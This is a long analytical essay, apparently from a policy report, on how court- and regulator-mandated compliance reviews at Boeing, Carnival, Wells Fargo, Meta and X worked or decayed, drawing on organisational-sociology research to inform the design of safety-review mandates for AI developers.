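Judge O'Connor thought the new deal failed to hold Boeing accountable. Jalopnik's *Judge Allows DOJ To Drop Criminal Charges Against Boeing Over Fatal Crashes* quotes his objection that the government had wanted a monitor because Boeing had failed to reform on its own, but now trusted it to reform with "a consultant of its own choosing". He still dismissed the case on November 6, 2025, because he had no power to block the dismissal merely for disagreeing with prosecutors about the public interest. The Justice Department had argued that a trial might end with no further punishment. Victims' families appealed and lost in March 2026.

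Boeing paid a great deal of money, but it never faced the trial it had risked under its DPA. Prosecutors found that it had broken that agreement, which had no monitor, and then reached a second agreement with the company that also had no monitor.

### Carnival: preparing the ships before the auditors came

Carnival had much closer supervision. In 2017, a court sentenced its subsidiary Princess Cruise Lines to a $40 million penalty and five years of probation for dumping oily waste at sea and falsifying ships' logs to hide it. During the probation, every Carnival cruise line that used American ports had to obey conditions set by the court. MarineLink's *Princess Cruises Pleads Guilty to Violating 'Magic Pipe' Probation* describes a court-approved environmental plan, under which an outside auditor inspected the company and a court-appointed monitor oversaw its compliance.

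Carnival soon made the audits less informative by sending teams to prepare ships before inspections, without telling the court. The auditor then could not safely assume that the rest of the fleet was in the same condition as the ships it inspected. Teams at an AI company could similarly fix a model's answers to the questions they expect a reviewer to ask.

In June 2019, Carnival and Princess admitted six violations of probation, including the secret visits. Staff had also falsified training records and discharged plastic into Bahamian waters. The Justice Department's *Princess Cruise Lines and its Parent Company Plead Guilty to Environmental Probation* attributes the violations to senior management and reports a $20 million penalty. The penalty was about 0.1% of Carnival's revenue that year.

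The new terms were tougher. According to gCaptain, Carnival had to appoint a new chief compliance officer, pay for 15 extra audits a year on top of about 31 ship audits, and have its chief executive accept management's responsibility in a statement to all staff. It would also pay up to $10 million a day if it missed deadlines for restructuring its compliance work.

Even then, Carnival did not fully carry out one central reform, an independent office to investigate incidents. Managers stopped the investigators from deciding the scope of their inquiries, and interfered with and delayed their draft reports. In an October 2021 letter to the judge, which FinChannel quotes, the monitor and auditor blamed "a culture that seeks to minimize or avoid information that is negative". Princess pleaded guilty to a second probation violation in January 2022 and paid another $1 million. Carnival had to make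 the office report directly to a committee of its board.

The investigations office existed and employed investigators, so a checklist would have shown it as complete, but it did not control its own work. The monitor and auditor noticed this because they had stayed for years and could see how managers treated the office. By then, only a few months of the five-year probation remained.

### Wells Fargo: no growth until the repairs were done

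In 2016, regulators revealed that Wells Fargo employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened huge numbers of accounts without customers' permission. In February 2018, the Federal Reserve ordered the bank to improve its governance and risk management. Until it did, its total assets could not exceed their level at the end of 2017, $1.95 trillion.

A cap on assets hurts a bank because loans are assets. Wells Fargo could still make new loans, but it had to keep its total assets under the cap while rivals grew. The cap stayed in place until the bank could show that it had fixed its problems, and nobody had to prove a new violation to keep it there.

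It took the bank more than seven years to get the cap removed. The order required an outside firm to review the bank's improvements, and the Federal Reserve then did its own assessment. The Federal Reserve (2025) removed the cap on June 3, 2025, after deciding that the bank had met the conditions, but kept the rest of the order in force. To end the rest, the bank had to show that its improvements had made the programme effective, and it completed a second outside review. The Federal Reserve (2026) ended the order on March 5, 2026.

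In 2020 Wells Fargo also settled with prosecutors over the same sales practices, paying $3 billion and signing a DPA with a three-year term. The Federal Reserve kept the growth cap in force for more than two years after that term ended, evidently because it thought the bank had not finished fixing its problems. The two authorities were judging different things, but a fixed term would have been a poor guide to when the bank was ready.

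Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who had led its bank supervision, credited Wells Fargo's improvement to focused management, strong board oversight and strict supervision. He said all three would have to continue (quoted in Reg Report, *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo*, 2025).

### Who was looking, what delay cost and what ended it

| | Boeing's 2021 DPA | Carnival's probation | Wells Fargo's growth cap |
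|---|---|---|---|
| Who was looking | Boeing, which reported to prosecutors | A court-appointed monitor, an outside auditor and a judge | Outside reviewers and the Federal Reserve |
| What the company lost while out of compliance | Little beyond the risk of prosecution | Occasional penalties; from 2019, up to $10 million a day for missed deadlines | The chance to grow, every day |
| What ended it | Three years were due to end it; prosecutors then found a breach | A five-year term | Proof that the bank had met the conditions |

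Carnival has the longest list of recorded failures during supervision, partly because it had the most people looking for them. Boeing's failure to build a proper compliance programme surfaced only at the end, so the official records in early 2023 would have made Boeing look more reformed than Carnival.

Carnival's case also shows that finding problems is not enough to solve them. Its monitor and auditor had access, years to do the work, and a judge who read their letters, yet managers kept interfering with the investigators. The 2019 penalty may have been too small to matter to a company of that size. The accompanying daily penalties were a better idea because they made delay expensive, although they applied only to certain deadlines.

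The asset cap cost Wells Fargo money every month it stayed in place, and it had no end date. Managers therefore had a reason to finish the repairs even if they saw little value in them. Under a fixed term, a company can do the minimum and wait for the end date, unless someone finds a breach and is willing to act on it. The Boeing case suggests that such enforcement is unreliable.

For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent to the growth cap might be a ban on releasing more capable models until an outside reviewer has shown that the company's safety review works. An enforcer might hesitate to impose such a severe measure, particularly if competitors could carry on as before. A cap also gives a company a strong reason to look reformed, so it depends on assessors who can tell whether the reform is real.

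Three cases cannot show which of these features made the difference. Wells Fargo had outside reviewers, a continuing cost and an end that depended on performance, so their effects cannot be separated in its case. American Banker's *Wells Fargo fully sheds Fed's massive 2018 enforcement order* reports that the bank also had a new chief executive from 2019 and, at one point, more than a dozen regulatory orders. Banks are used to close supervision, whereas an AI company might fight a cap in court or move work abroad.

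The choice of cases is also a problem, because all three involved famous companies and scandals that drew sustained press attention. Monitorships that succeeded or failed quietly are much harder to study because their reports are secret. The evidence that Wells Fargo reformed comes largely from the regulator that had ordered it to. The Federal Reserve ended its order only in March 2026, so it is too early to know whether the bank will keep its improvements without the order.

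## The privacy reviews ordered at Meta and X

Meta and X have been under FTC orders since the early 2010s, when they were called Facebook and Twitter. Both companies now belong to groups that build frontier AI models. Their current orders require them to review new and modified products for risks to personal data before launch. These reviews are among the oldest that an outside body has imposed on products at any AI developer.

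The reviews cover only personal information, so reviewers would not have to consider whether a chatbot could encourage a teenager to self-harm. But a safety mandate would need a similar procedure, and automation at Meta and a change of owner at X have put this one under serious strain.

### Facebook's first order and Cambridge Analytica

In 2011, the FTC accused Facebook of telling users they could restrict who saw their information but still sharing it with outside app makers. Facebook settled, and the FTC's 2012 order required a privacy programme that addressed the risks of new and existing products, with an outside assessment every two years for 20 years. The order let Facebook decide what a product review should contain and who could approve a launch.

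While that order was in force, the developer of a personality quiz on Facebook collected data about the people who took it and their friends. He passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook later estimated the data might have covered up to 87 million people. A newspaper exposed the transfer in December 2015. In its assessment for the two years to February 2017, the accounting firm PwC nonetheless concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively.

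An accurate assessment of this kind can still miss the problem. PwC tested controls that Facebook had chosen and described, and the order let it rely mainly on what managers told it. When the quiz ran, Facebook allowed apps to collect data about users' friends, so checking whether staff followed company procedures would not have exposed that practice. The developer then passed the data on outside Facebook's systems, where the company did little checking.

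### What the 2020 order requires

In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a far more detailed order. The FTC had found reason to believe that the company was not complying with the first one, according to the court's short history in *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*. The new order took effect in April 2020. Its main provisions are these:

- Before launching any new or modified product, service or practice, Meta must review the risks to personal information and record the outcome.
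- If the product poses a material risk, Meta must also write a fuller report on the data involved and the safeguards. The order's examples of material risk include completely new products, products aimed at minors, and products that use health, financial or biometric data.
- Compliance officers run the programme and report every quarter to the chief executive and the assessor. The chief executive cannot remove them without the approval of a privacy committee of the board.
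- Only independent directors may sit on that committee. A separate nominating committee chooses them, and removing one takes a supermajority.
- Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and the compliance officers must each certify to the FTC every quarter that the privacy programme complies with the order, and every year that the company complies with all of it. A false certificate can expose the person who signed it to civil and criminal penalties.
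- Every two years, an assessor approved by the FTC examines the programme. The assessor may not rely primarily on management's assertions.
- The order lasts for 20 years, until 2040.

Several of these provisions address failures under the first order. The assessor has to look at evidence, and the people who run the programme have some protection from the chief executive. The requirement to review "modified" products would also close the gap in the invented Larch settlement.

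The order does much less to give reviewers the power to stop a launch. Meta has to record whether a review ended in approval, conditional approval or rejection, but no clause forbids it from launching a product that the reviewers rejected. Such a launch would be hard to reconcile with Meta's duty to control known risks, and Zuckerberg would still have to sign the certificates. Even so, the order largely relies on Meta's own managers to delay a product after a bad review.

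### The assessor's findings and the fight to change the order

The assessor's first report, in 2021, identified gaps and weaknesses in Meta's privacy programme. In May 2023 the FTC cited them as a reason to tighten the order, saying they were broad and significant enough to put the public at substantial risk.

The FTC also alleged that Meta had misled users. Its *Proposed Decision and Order* focused on two promises. Facebook had announced in April 2018 that apps would lose access to a user's data after 90 days without use, but some apps kept receiving it until June 2020. It had also told parents that children on its Messenger Kids app could talk only to contacts the parents had approved, but coding errors let some children join group chats and video calls with unapproved people.

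These two failures are weak evidence about the 2020 reviews. Facebook fixed the last Messenger Kids error in July 2019, and the data sharing overlapped with the 2020 order for only about two months. Meta also points out in its response that it disclosed the errors itself. The assessor's findings are stronger evidence because they concern the programme that the order created. But that programme was still in its first year, and some gaps were likely in any system of that size.

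The FTC proposed to bar Meta from profiting from minors' data, including by using it to train AI models. It also proposed to stop Meta from launching new or modified products until the assessor had confirmed in writing that the privacy programme had no material gaps. This launch ban would have worked much like the growth cap at Wells Fargo.

Meta contests the facts and denies that the FTC may rewrite a settlement in this way. The argument over who has that power has taken up most of the time since:

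- In November 2023, Judge Timothy Kelly, who had approved the settlement, declined to stop the FTC. He ruled that he had not kept jurisdiction over the agreement, as MediaPost's *Meta Renews Battle With FTC Over Teen Data* explains.
- In January 2024, the FTC (2024) decided that it did have the authority to modify consent orders. That March, the D.C. Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington, observed that Meta may have accepted the modification procedure when it consented to the order.
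- In May 2025, the appeals court ruled that Kelly did have jurisdiction after all and returned the case to him, reviving Meta's challenge.
- In April 2026, the government opposed Meta's renewed request to block the FTC. Its lawyers argued that Meta had negotiated the settlement under a law that lets the agency modify its own orders, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026).
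- In November 2026, Meta's lawyer was still arguing in court that the judge, and not the FTC, had exclusive jurisdiction, as Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reported.

The 2020 order remains in force, and the FTC could still seek penalties for breaches. But three and a half years after declaring the programme deficient, the agency has not managed to add any requirements.

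State authorities have moved faster. In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for false statements about its privacy practices, including some it made after the Cambridge Analytica scandal (Law360, *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*). Meta had argued that the state had proved no harm and that the penalty should be at most $3.45 billion (Law360, *Judge Should Penalize Meta $40B In Latest Trial, NM Argues*). The jury judged Meta's public statements, not whether its product reviews worked. Still, a company whose reviewers knew how it used personal data should have been able to describe that use truthfully. Meta has also settled with 29 states over harms to young users (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*).

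### Automated reviews at Meta

For years, Meta's engineers needed approval from risk assessors, who were mostly human, before sending an update to billions of users. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), an NPR investigation based on internal documents, reported that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments.

Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases receives an "instant decision" from an AI system. The decision lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team confirms that it has met those requirements before launching. People still review some projects, for instance when the risks are new or the team wants advice, but human review is no longer the default, and the product team decides whether to ask for it.

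Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle new and complex issues, and that it was auditing the automated decisions. Allyn and Bond found that the company was also considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, said that most product managers and engineers were not privacy experts and had little incentive to prioritise privacy. He added that some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks.

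Both sides can cite the 2020 order, which requires a review before every launch but does not require a human to carry it out. The order also distinguishes ordinary changes from those with a material risk, so a company could reasonably give the riskier ones more attention. On that reading, an automated check of a new button colour complies with the order and frees reviewers for harder cases. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told NPR that automation could cut duplicated effort but would need human checks.

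Meta's defence is weaker for products aimed at minors, because the order names them as an example of material risk. Automating privacy reviews of those products would be hard to describe as automating low-risk decisions. The order covers only personal information, so Meta could abandon its reviews of violent or false content without breaking it. Meta calls these "integrity" reviews, but in FTC orders "integrity" means protecting data from corruption or unauthorised destruction.

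For everything else, the main question is who decides that a change is low-risk. The assessor is not allowed to rely primarily on management's assertions, yet the automated review starts from the product team's own questionnaire answers. A team could describe a risky change as routine, by mistake or because it was rushed, and the system might never detect the omission.

Meta's audits could catch such errors, but the audits would need to be large. Suppose that Meta made 1,000 changes a month, automated 900 of the reviews, and wrongly cleared 2% of those. Each month, 18 risky changes would reach users without human review. An auditor who rechecked 45 of the 900 would find none of the 18 in about four months out of ten. Meta has not published its real error rate, which would be a better measure of the system than the share of reviews it has automated.

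In October 2025, Meta laid off staff in its risk review organisation and told them that automation had reduced the need for their jobs. The layoffs make the automation harder to reverse, because Meta would have fewer experienced people to take the work back if an audit found that the automated system was clearing risky products. They also leave fewer people who might object to a product before it launches.

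### Twitter's two orders

Twitter's first order came in 2011, after hackers got into its internal systems. It required a security programme and an outside assessment every two years. According to X Corp.'s *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026), in which the company asks the FTC to release it from its current order, Twitter then targeted advertising for more than six years, from 2013 to 2019, using phone numbers and email addresses that users had supplied to secure their accounts. Twitter itself discovered the practice and disclosed it in October 2019.

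About three assessment periods passed in those six years. An advertising team had found a profitable use for data the company already held. The assessors' job was to examine security, which nobody had breached, and the order did not require anyone to review decisions like the advertising team's.

In May 2022, Twitter paid a $150 million penalty and accepted a new order that runs until 2042. The order requires product reviews like Facebook's, with some useful additions. If Twitter decides a change poses no material risk, it must write down why. If there is a material risk, Twitter must list in the report any safeguards it considered but did not adopt, with a reason for each. It must also treat any new way of collecting or using personal data as a new product. Under that rule, the advertising team's decision would have needed a review.

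The order has two weaknesses. After the first assessment, the company keeps the assessor's reports and sends them to the FTC only if the agency asks. The company must also report on the programme to its board every quarter, but this is a check only if the board is independent of the person running the company.

### What happened after the sale

Elon Musk took over Twitter on October 27, 2022, and became its only director. The quarterly reports that were supposed to go to the board would now go only to Musk, who was also ordering the launches. The chief information security officer and the chief compliance officer resigned on November 9, and the chief privacy officer resigned the next day. Under the new order, Twitter had 180 days, ending on November 22, to set up its privacy and security programme.

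In July 2023, X asked a federal court to end the order. The Justice Department replied that September with its *Opposition to X Corp.'s Motion for Protective Order* (2023), which drew on sworn testimony from two of the executives who had left. Lea Kissner, the former security chief, testified that product launch reviews and other controls were "effectively dismantled", according to extracts in Fortune (2023). About half of the security controls had no designated owner. Damien Kieran, the former privacy chief, testified that after the layoffs nobody was responsible for about 37% of the privacy controls.

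Kissner also testified that Twitter Blue, the paid subscription that Musk wanted to release quickly, launched without the usual security and privacy review. This is the clearest failure in either company's record. The mandate was less than six months old and plainly covered a new subscription product, but the threat of further penalties did not slow the launch.

The government chose these extracts from the testimony to win a motion, and both witnesses left within two weeks of the takeover, so they could describe its first days much better than the months that followed. Fortune (2023) reported that X accused the FTC of bias and called the inquiry "an investigation that has spiraled out of control". X said the agency had sent 16 demand letters since the takeover. The court denied X's motion in November 2023.

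X's best evidence came from David Roque of the accounting firm EY, which was then its assessor. Roque testified that he felt the FTC was trying to influence the outcome before the work had started, and that the agency expected EY to find deficiencies. EY resigned in early 2023. If enforcers tell an assessor what to find, they undermine the independence that makes its report useful. But X had just lost its security, privacy and compliance chiefs and its whole internal audit team, so it was reasonable to expect deficiencies.

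Reviewers prevailed at least once. In late 2022, Musk invited journalists to examine Twitter's internal records. Check My Ads (2026), an advertising watchdog, cites the FTC's later account that security staff intervened to prevent a breach of the order. Employees who could point to a legal duty were apparently able to restrain even a very determined owner. But they acted on their own initiative, and the outcome depended on who remained after the layoffs.

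### X's request to be released

X gives a very different account in its May 2026 petition. It quotes FTI Consulting, the assessor that replaced EY, as finding that X had "implemented and maintained" the required programme. X also says that the assessment found no material noncompliance and that it has never violated the order.

FTI's finding does not refute the testimony about 2022, because the assessment that X quotes covers May 2023 to May 2025. The launch reviews could have collapsed after the takeover and recovered later. FTI's first assessment would be the most relevant document, since it had to cover the year of the takeover, but the public parts of the petition quote only the later one. X also chose the quotations and blacked out parts of the text around them, so they are best read as X's account of a favourable report.

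X makes three arguments that bear on whether a review can outlast its mandate. One is that Twitter no longer exists in any meaningful sense, a change X compares to National Comics becoming DC Comics. However, the order binds Twitter's "successors and assigns", a phrase that lawyers include for exactly this situation. Otherwise, a company could escape an order through a sale.

The company also promises that its programme would continue because other laws require much of the same work. The EU's data protection law requires impact assessments only for uses of data that are likely to pose a high risk, whereas X's order requires at least a short assessment of every new or modified product that uses personal data. Reviews of smaller changes would therefore be the most likely to stop, yet the misuse of phone numbers began as an unremarkable engineering decision.

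Finally, X argues that the order holds back American AI by adding "friction into product development where speed and agility are essential". It puts the cost at nearly $17 million since 2022, or a little over $4 million a year. A review before launch is meant to add some friction. An enforcer should want to know how much of that money paid for reviews and how much for answering the FTC's letters, but the petition does not separate the two.

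The order has less to do with AI than this argument implies. xAI, Musk's AI company, bought X in March 2025. The order requires reviews at X and the businesses it controls, but xAI owns X, so a product that xAI launches by itself probably doesn't need a review unless a court treats xAI as X's successor. The order also excludes information that users intend to make public, so X could probably supply public posts to train xAI's Grok models without a review under the order. A new Grok feature on X that used private messages would need one.

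The FTC (2026) asked for public comments on X's petition in June and does not appear to have announced a decision. Twelve states led by Iowa support the petition, while privacy groups oppose it, according to MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses* (2026). EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, filed its objection with 14 other groups. In *X petition could drive changes to 20-year US FTC consent orders*, Swift (2026) expects other large technology companies to ask for the same treatment if X succeeds.

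The decision has also become more political. X cites the FTC's reversal of the Rytr order as a precedent. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ended the commissioners' independence from the president (Law360, *The End Of An 'Independent' FTC*). X warns that a hostile administration could use the order to punish it for the opinions it hosts. The loss of independence would also let a friendly administration release a company for reasons unrelated to privacy.

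### The four tests applied

| Test | Meta | X |
|---|---|---|
| The review still takes place | Yes, though software now does much of it | It broke down after the 2022 sale, according to former executives; the assessor later found the programme in place |
| It covers the intended decisions | Mostly, for personal data, if the system labels risks correctly | Broadly on paper, but probably not xAI's own products or the use of public posts |
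| It can change those decisions | Doubtful for automated reviews, because product teams usually decide whether a human looks | It failed with Twitter Blue; staff reportedly succeeded over the journalists' access; later record unknown |
| It outlasts supervision | Too early to tell: the order runs to 2040 | Too early to tell: the order runs to 2042, but X wants it to end in 2026 |

Neither company is a clear case of a hollow review. In late 2022, X did not carry out the review of a major product at all. Meta's reviews look more vulnerable to becoming hollow, because every launch can still produce a completed form while fewer people have the time or standing to object.

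The third test is the hardest to settle from public evidence, but records kept under the orders could settle it. Both companies must document whether reviewers approved, conditionally approved or rejected a product, and X must also explain why it turned down possible safeguards. If the FTC demands X's files, X must provide them within 14 days. Before ruling on the petition, the FTC could compare the documented decisions with what X launched.

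## How a review loses its effect while its paperwork continues

An enforcer can easily spot a missing review form, but can't tell from a completed form alone whether the review changed anything. A company under a mandate therefore has a stronger reason to keep filing forms than to keep acting on them.

Meyer and Rowan (1977) gave the standard explanation of this pattern in *Institutionalized Organizations*. They argued that organisations adopt many of their offices, policies and procedures because outsiders expect them, whether or not these help with the work. A hospital or school with the expected departments gains trust, money and some protection against claims of negligence. But general rules often fit particular jobs badly, and following them closely can be slow. Organisations therefore drift into decoupling, keeping the formal structure while letting people work around it.

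Decoupling persists partly because organisations avoid measuring their results. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals define their job as treating patients and try to ignore data on how many they cure. An AI company could similarly count its completed reviews without finding out how many made a product safer. This can happen without anyone lying. Staff assume their colleagues are doing their jobs, and outsiders take the procedures at face value because a close inspection would suggest distrust.

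The paper is theoretical and does not test these claims. It predicts that decoupling will be most common where outsiders find it hard to judge the results of the work. AI safety fits that description well, because a launch that harmed nobody may have been safe or just lucky.

### Six ways to weaken a review

A company can keep its reviewers in place and still review less by narrowing the definition of what needs a review. Mandates use terms such as "new product" or "material risk", and someone at the company has to decide what they cover. That person hears from colleagues whose launches a broad reading would delay, and rarely from the users it would protect. Each exemption may be sensible, since a bug fix hardly needs a safety review and a slightly larger change looks much like a bug fix. After enough of these decisions, a model with new abilities can be released as an "update", as the voice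 mode was in the invented Larch settlement.

Someone must apply even a broad definition to each launch, and companies often leave that to the product team. Meta's automated reviews, for example, start from the team's own answers. The team knows its product best, but it also bears the delay if it calls the launch risky. Even honest mistakes tend to be corrected only when a team wrongly calls a launch risky, because the reviewers soon tell it so, while a team that wrongly calls a launch safe may never hear about it. Developers' accounts of their products can also be wrong. *Digital Markets and Hidden Noncompliance* examined more than 2,500 apps in Google's Spanish app store after the EU's top court struck down an agreement on sending personal data to the United States. It found a gap between developers' stated privacy policies and their apps' actual transfers of data abroad.

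A review that comes too late can be useless even when it covers the right launches. Product managers like to set a launch date early because engineers, advertisers and customers plan around it. If reviewers first see the product a week before that date, an objection means breaking promises and throwing away finished work. A reviewer who would have rejected the design in its first month may then settle for a warning label. The company can still truthfully record that the review came before the launch. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) describes something similar in employment, where managers used formal personnel policies after the fact to justify discriminatory decisions.

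Reviewers are also an obvious target for budget cuts, because their salaries appear in the budget and the harm they prevented does not. If launches double while the review team shrinks by half, each launch gets a quarter of the attention, but the company can still report that it reviewed every one. Replacing a senior reviewer with a junior one saves less but may do as much damage, since the junior reviewer would have to stand up to a vice-president to stop a launch. Krieger and colleagues cite earlier studies of employers that created anti-discrimination offices but gave them no real authority over managers.

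A well-staffed team can still fail if the company withholds information from it. Product teams would rather send their best test results, and company lawyers may discourage people from writing about a danger because a plaintiff could later use the document in court. Carnival's managers went as far as preparing ships before audits, but a company may simply want to avoid close inspection, which, as Meyer and Rowan point out, tends to create a public record of an organisation's failings. At an AI company, a reviewer might receive a two-page summary of the safety tests and no access to the model.

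The remaining mechanism is that forms replace judgement. Forms take little effort, help people remember routine checks, and give the company something to show an enforcer. But if every question is about procedure, such as whether the team consulted the child-safety guidelines, nobody has to decide whether the product is safe for children. A team can then answer every question truthfully about a dangerous product. Chapman and colleagues list standalone employee training among the remedies that may underperform, perhaps for a similar reason. A company can prove that its staff attended a course much more easily than it can prove that they behaved differently afterwards.

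Each of these changes makes the others more likely. Overworked reviewers, for example, have reason to welcome a narrower definition and a shorter form.

### Modest losses multiply

A hypothetical example shows how much damage the changes can do together. A company makes 1,000 launches a year, 100 of them risky. When every launch gets a full review, reviewers catch the problem in 70% of the risky ones, and 90% of those catches lead to a fix. The company therefore fixes 63 risky launches a year (100 × 0.7 × 0.9).

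Suppose that product teams start to classify their own launches and send only 40% of the risky ones to review. The reviewers are as good as before, but the company now fixes only 25. If it also holds reviews so late that only half of the problems they catch lead to a change, it fixes 14. Every launch still has a form, even if it is only the team's statement that no review was necessary.

| | Risky launches reviewed | Problems caught | Launches fixed | Forms filed |
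|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 100 | 70 | 63 | 1,000 |
| Teams send only 40% of risky launches | 40 | 28 | 25 | 1,000 |
| Teams send 40%, and half of catches lead to a change | 40 | 28 | 14 | 1,000 |
| Every rate falls by a fifth from full review | 80 | 45 | 32 | 1,000 |

A narrow definition or a lenient self-classification lowers the share of risky launches that reviewers see. Thin staffing, poor information and box-ticking lower the share of problems they catch, and late timing and low seniority lower the share of catches that lead to a change. These losses multiply, so if each share falls by a fifth, the review keeps only about half its effect (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), even though each manager involved could fairly call their own cut modest.

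Repairing only one part of the review restores just some of its effect. If the company that fixes 14 launches went back to reviewing every risky one but still acted on only half of the problems it found, it would fix 35, little more than half of the original 63.

The example assumes that teams choose at random which risky launches to keep from review. The harm would be smaller than the counts suggest if teams still submitted the most dangerous launches, and larger if they hid them. The example also leaves out deterrence. Teams that expect a serious review may fix problems before anyone asks, and they might make fewer of those fixes if the review weakened.

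### How courts and regulators come to accept the paperwork

Ineffective reviews would not last long if enforcers routinely looked beyond the paperwork. The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed a theory of why enforcers often don't, which she called legal endogeneity. She argued that the organisations a law is supposed to control help decide what the law means.

Her main example was employment discrimination. American statutes banned it but did not tell employers which internal procedures to adopt. Employers responded with written policies, complaints procedures and equal-opportunity offices. These spread until they looked like a normal part of being a law-abiding employer. Judges then began to treat the procedures as evidence that an employer had not discriminated, which gave other employers reason to think that having the procedures was enough.

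Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly inferred fair treatment from the mere presence of a procedure. Krieger and colleagues then used the same opinions to study who won. Each procedure that a judge examined and found adequate cut an employee's odds of winning anything by about 70%, and each one that a judge relied on without properly examining it cut the odds by about two-thirds. Judges relied on procedures they hadn't properly examined almost twice as often as on ones they had examined and approved.

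In the harassment case *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), the employer's policy required the employee to complain first to her immediate supervisor, who was the man she accused. The policy also gave her no guarantee against retaliation. The court acknowledged these defects but ruled for the employer, reasoning that "any reasonable policy will do".

These figures do not prove that the procedures influenced the judges. Some judges may have decided for the employer first and then mentioned a complaints procedure to support the decision. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the link was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to be more favourable to employees. The link also held for rulings on whether to end a case before trial, when judges are not allowed to draw inferences against the employee.

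Judges were most likely to defer when they had to rule on something they could not observe, such as an employer's motives, and when the employee had little power. An enforcer judging a language model's safety faces a similar difficulty, and the users whom the review protects are rarely present. Enforcers may be even more tempted to defer when the review is mandated. In a discrimination case, a procedure is only evidence that the employer obeyed the law, whereas a mandated review is itself the legal duty, so a completed form already shows an enforcer much of what the mandate requires.

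Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, interviewed engineers, privacy professionals and executives at companies that sell compliance software, and found the same process under way in privacy law. Where the rules are vague, as he thinks FTC consent decrees often are, compliance staff decide what they mean in practice, and they tend to treat compliance as a way to protect the company from lawsuits and investigations. Clear rules have a different weakness, because many concern process, and software can generate the paper trail automatically. Waldman accepts that many privacy professionals work hard for users, but he thinks the pressures on them are stronger. His interviews are good evidence of how people in the industry understand their work, but they cannot measure how much privacy anyone lost as a result.

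Some companies may also deliberately create a compliance programme that has no effect. Krawiec, in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), pointed out that American law in many fields reduces a company's liability if it has an "effective" compliance programme. Courts struggle to judge whether a programme is effective, especially after something has gone wrong, while a company can easily copy the outward features of a good one. A company that profits from breaking the law can therefore get a lighter penalty without changing its conduct. Managers may be tempted to do this even when the company would lose overall, if they collect the gains and others bear most of the losses.

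Krawiec believes that most managers are sincere, but sincere companies have to buy the same programmes as insincere ones, because courts treat companies without them harshly. Outsiders therefore see the same hotlines and codes of conduct at both. The difference between her account and Meyer and Rowan's matters to enforcers, because heavier penalties for bad faith might deter a company that planned a hollow review but would do little about one that drifted into it in good faith.

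### When companies carry out their commitments

None of this means internal procedures always lose their effect. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), an essay on Edelman's book about civil rights law, leaves open the question of when symbolic structures might work. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) had already given part of an answer.

Short and Toffel studied a sample of American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, to see when a commitment to self-regulate led to better compliance practices and results. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that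 self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace enforcement that deters violations.

On this evidence, an imposed review starts with two disadvantages: the company usually agrees to it under threat, and often because it has already broken the rules. The one favourable condition an enforcer can supply is close surveillance, although a mandate against a single company doesn't put its competitors under the same scrutiny. The finding about threats needs some care, since facilities that volunteered may have been more willing from the start. Surveillance may also work less well for AI, because regulators can measure air pollution much more easily than the risks of a chatbot.

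Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found similar evidence in Chinese companies that held certificates for international management standards. How fully a company complied depended partly on how closely its customers monitored it and what penalties it expected from them, so a customer could learn rather little about compliance from the certificate alone.

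According to research that Krieger and colleagues cite, diversity training and networking programmes did little for women and minorities, but agreements that held employers to goals and timetables increased their numbers in management. Those agreements came from the same federal contracting rules that Miller studied. The managers of a safety review would likewise need to account for what happened to the risky launches, as well as for the number of forms completed.

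### Is the review decaying or just more efficient?

A company may have a good reason to cut back its review. In the invented example, 900 of the 1,000 launches were harmless, and fully reviewing each one wasted time that reviewers could have spent on the other 100. Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether decoupling makes organisations less effective overall, and they thought it might help in the long run by encouraging people to act in good faith.

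Suppose the company now sends only 150 launches to full review. If its screening is good, those 150 include 95 of the risky launches, and the company fixes 60. It does 850 fewer reviews than before and makes only three fewer fixes. If its screening is bad, the 150 include only 40 risky launches, and the company fixes 25. In both cases the company produces 150 reviews, 850 exemptions and 1,000 forms, so no one can tell from these counts whether the screening is good.

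As with Meta's automated approvals, reviewing a large enough random sample of the exempted launches could show whether the screening is good or bad. Bad screening leaves 60 risky launches among the 850, while good screening leaves five. If reviewers who catch 70% of problems fully reviewed 100 of the 850, chosen at random, they would find about five risky launches under bad screening and usually none under good screening. A company that has saved 850 reviews a year has time to do 100 for this check.

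If reviewers start objecting less often, data from after the launch would help explain why. Harm to users should rise if reviewers have given up objecting, but not if product teams have learned to fix problems early. Chapman and colleagues recommend universal-holdout experiments, in which a company withholds its product changes from a random group of users and compares that group with everyone else. This would work for common harms, such as compulsive use, but would be little help with a rare disaster, which might not happen to anyone in either group. For those risks, the company could slip products with known faults into the review and count how many the reviewers stop.

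## Writing the mandate: duties, powers, enforcers and end date

Good drafting can block several of the easy ways to weaken a safety review, though it cannot make managers want one. The drafter decides which launches reach the reviewers, what happens when they object, and who can act if the company ignores them.

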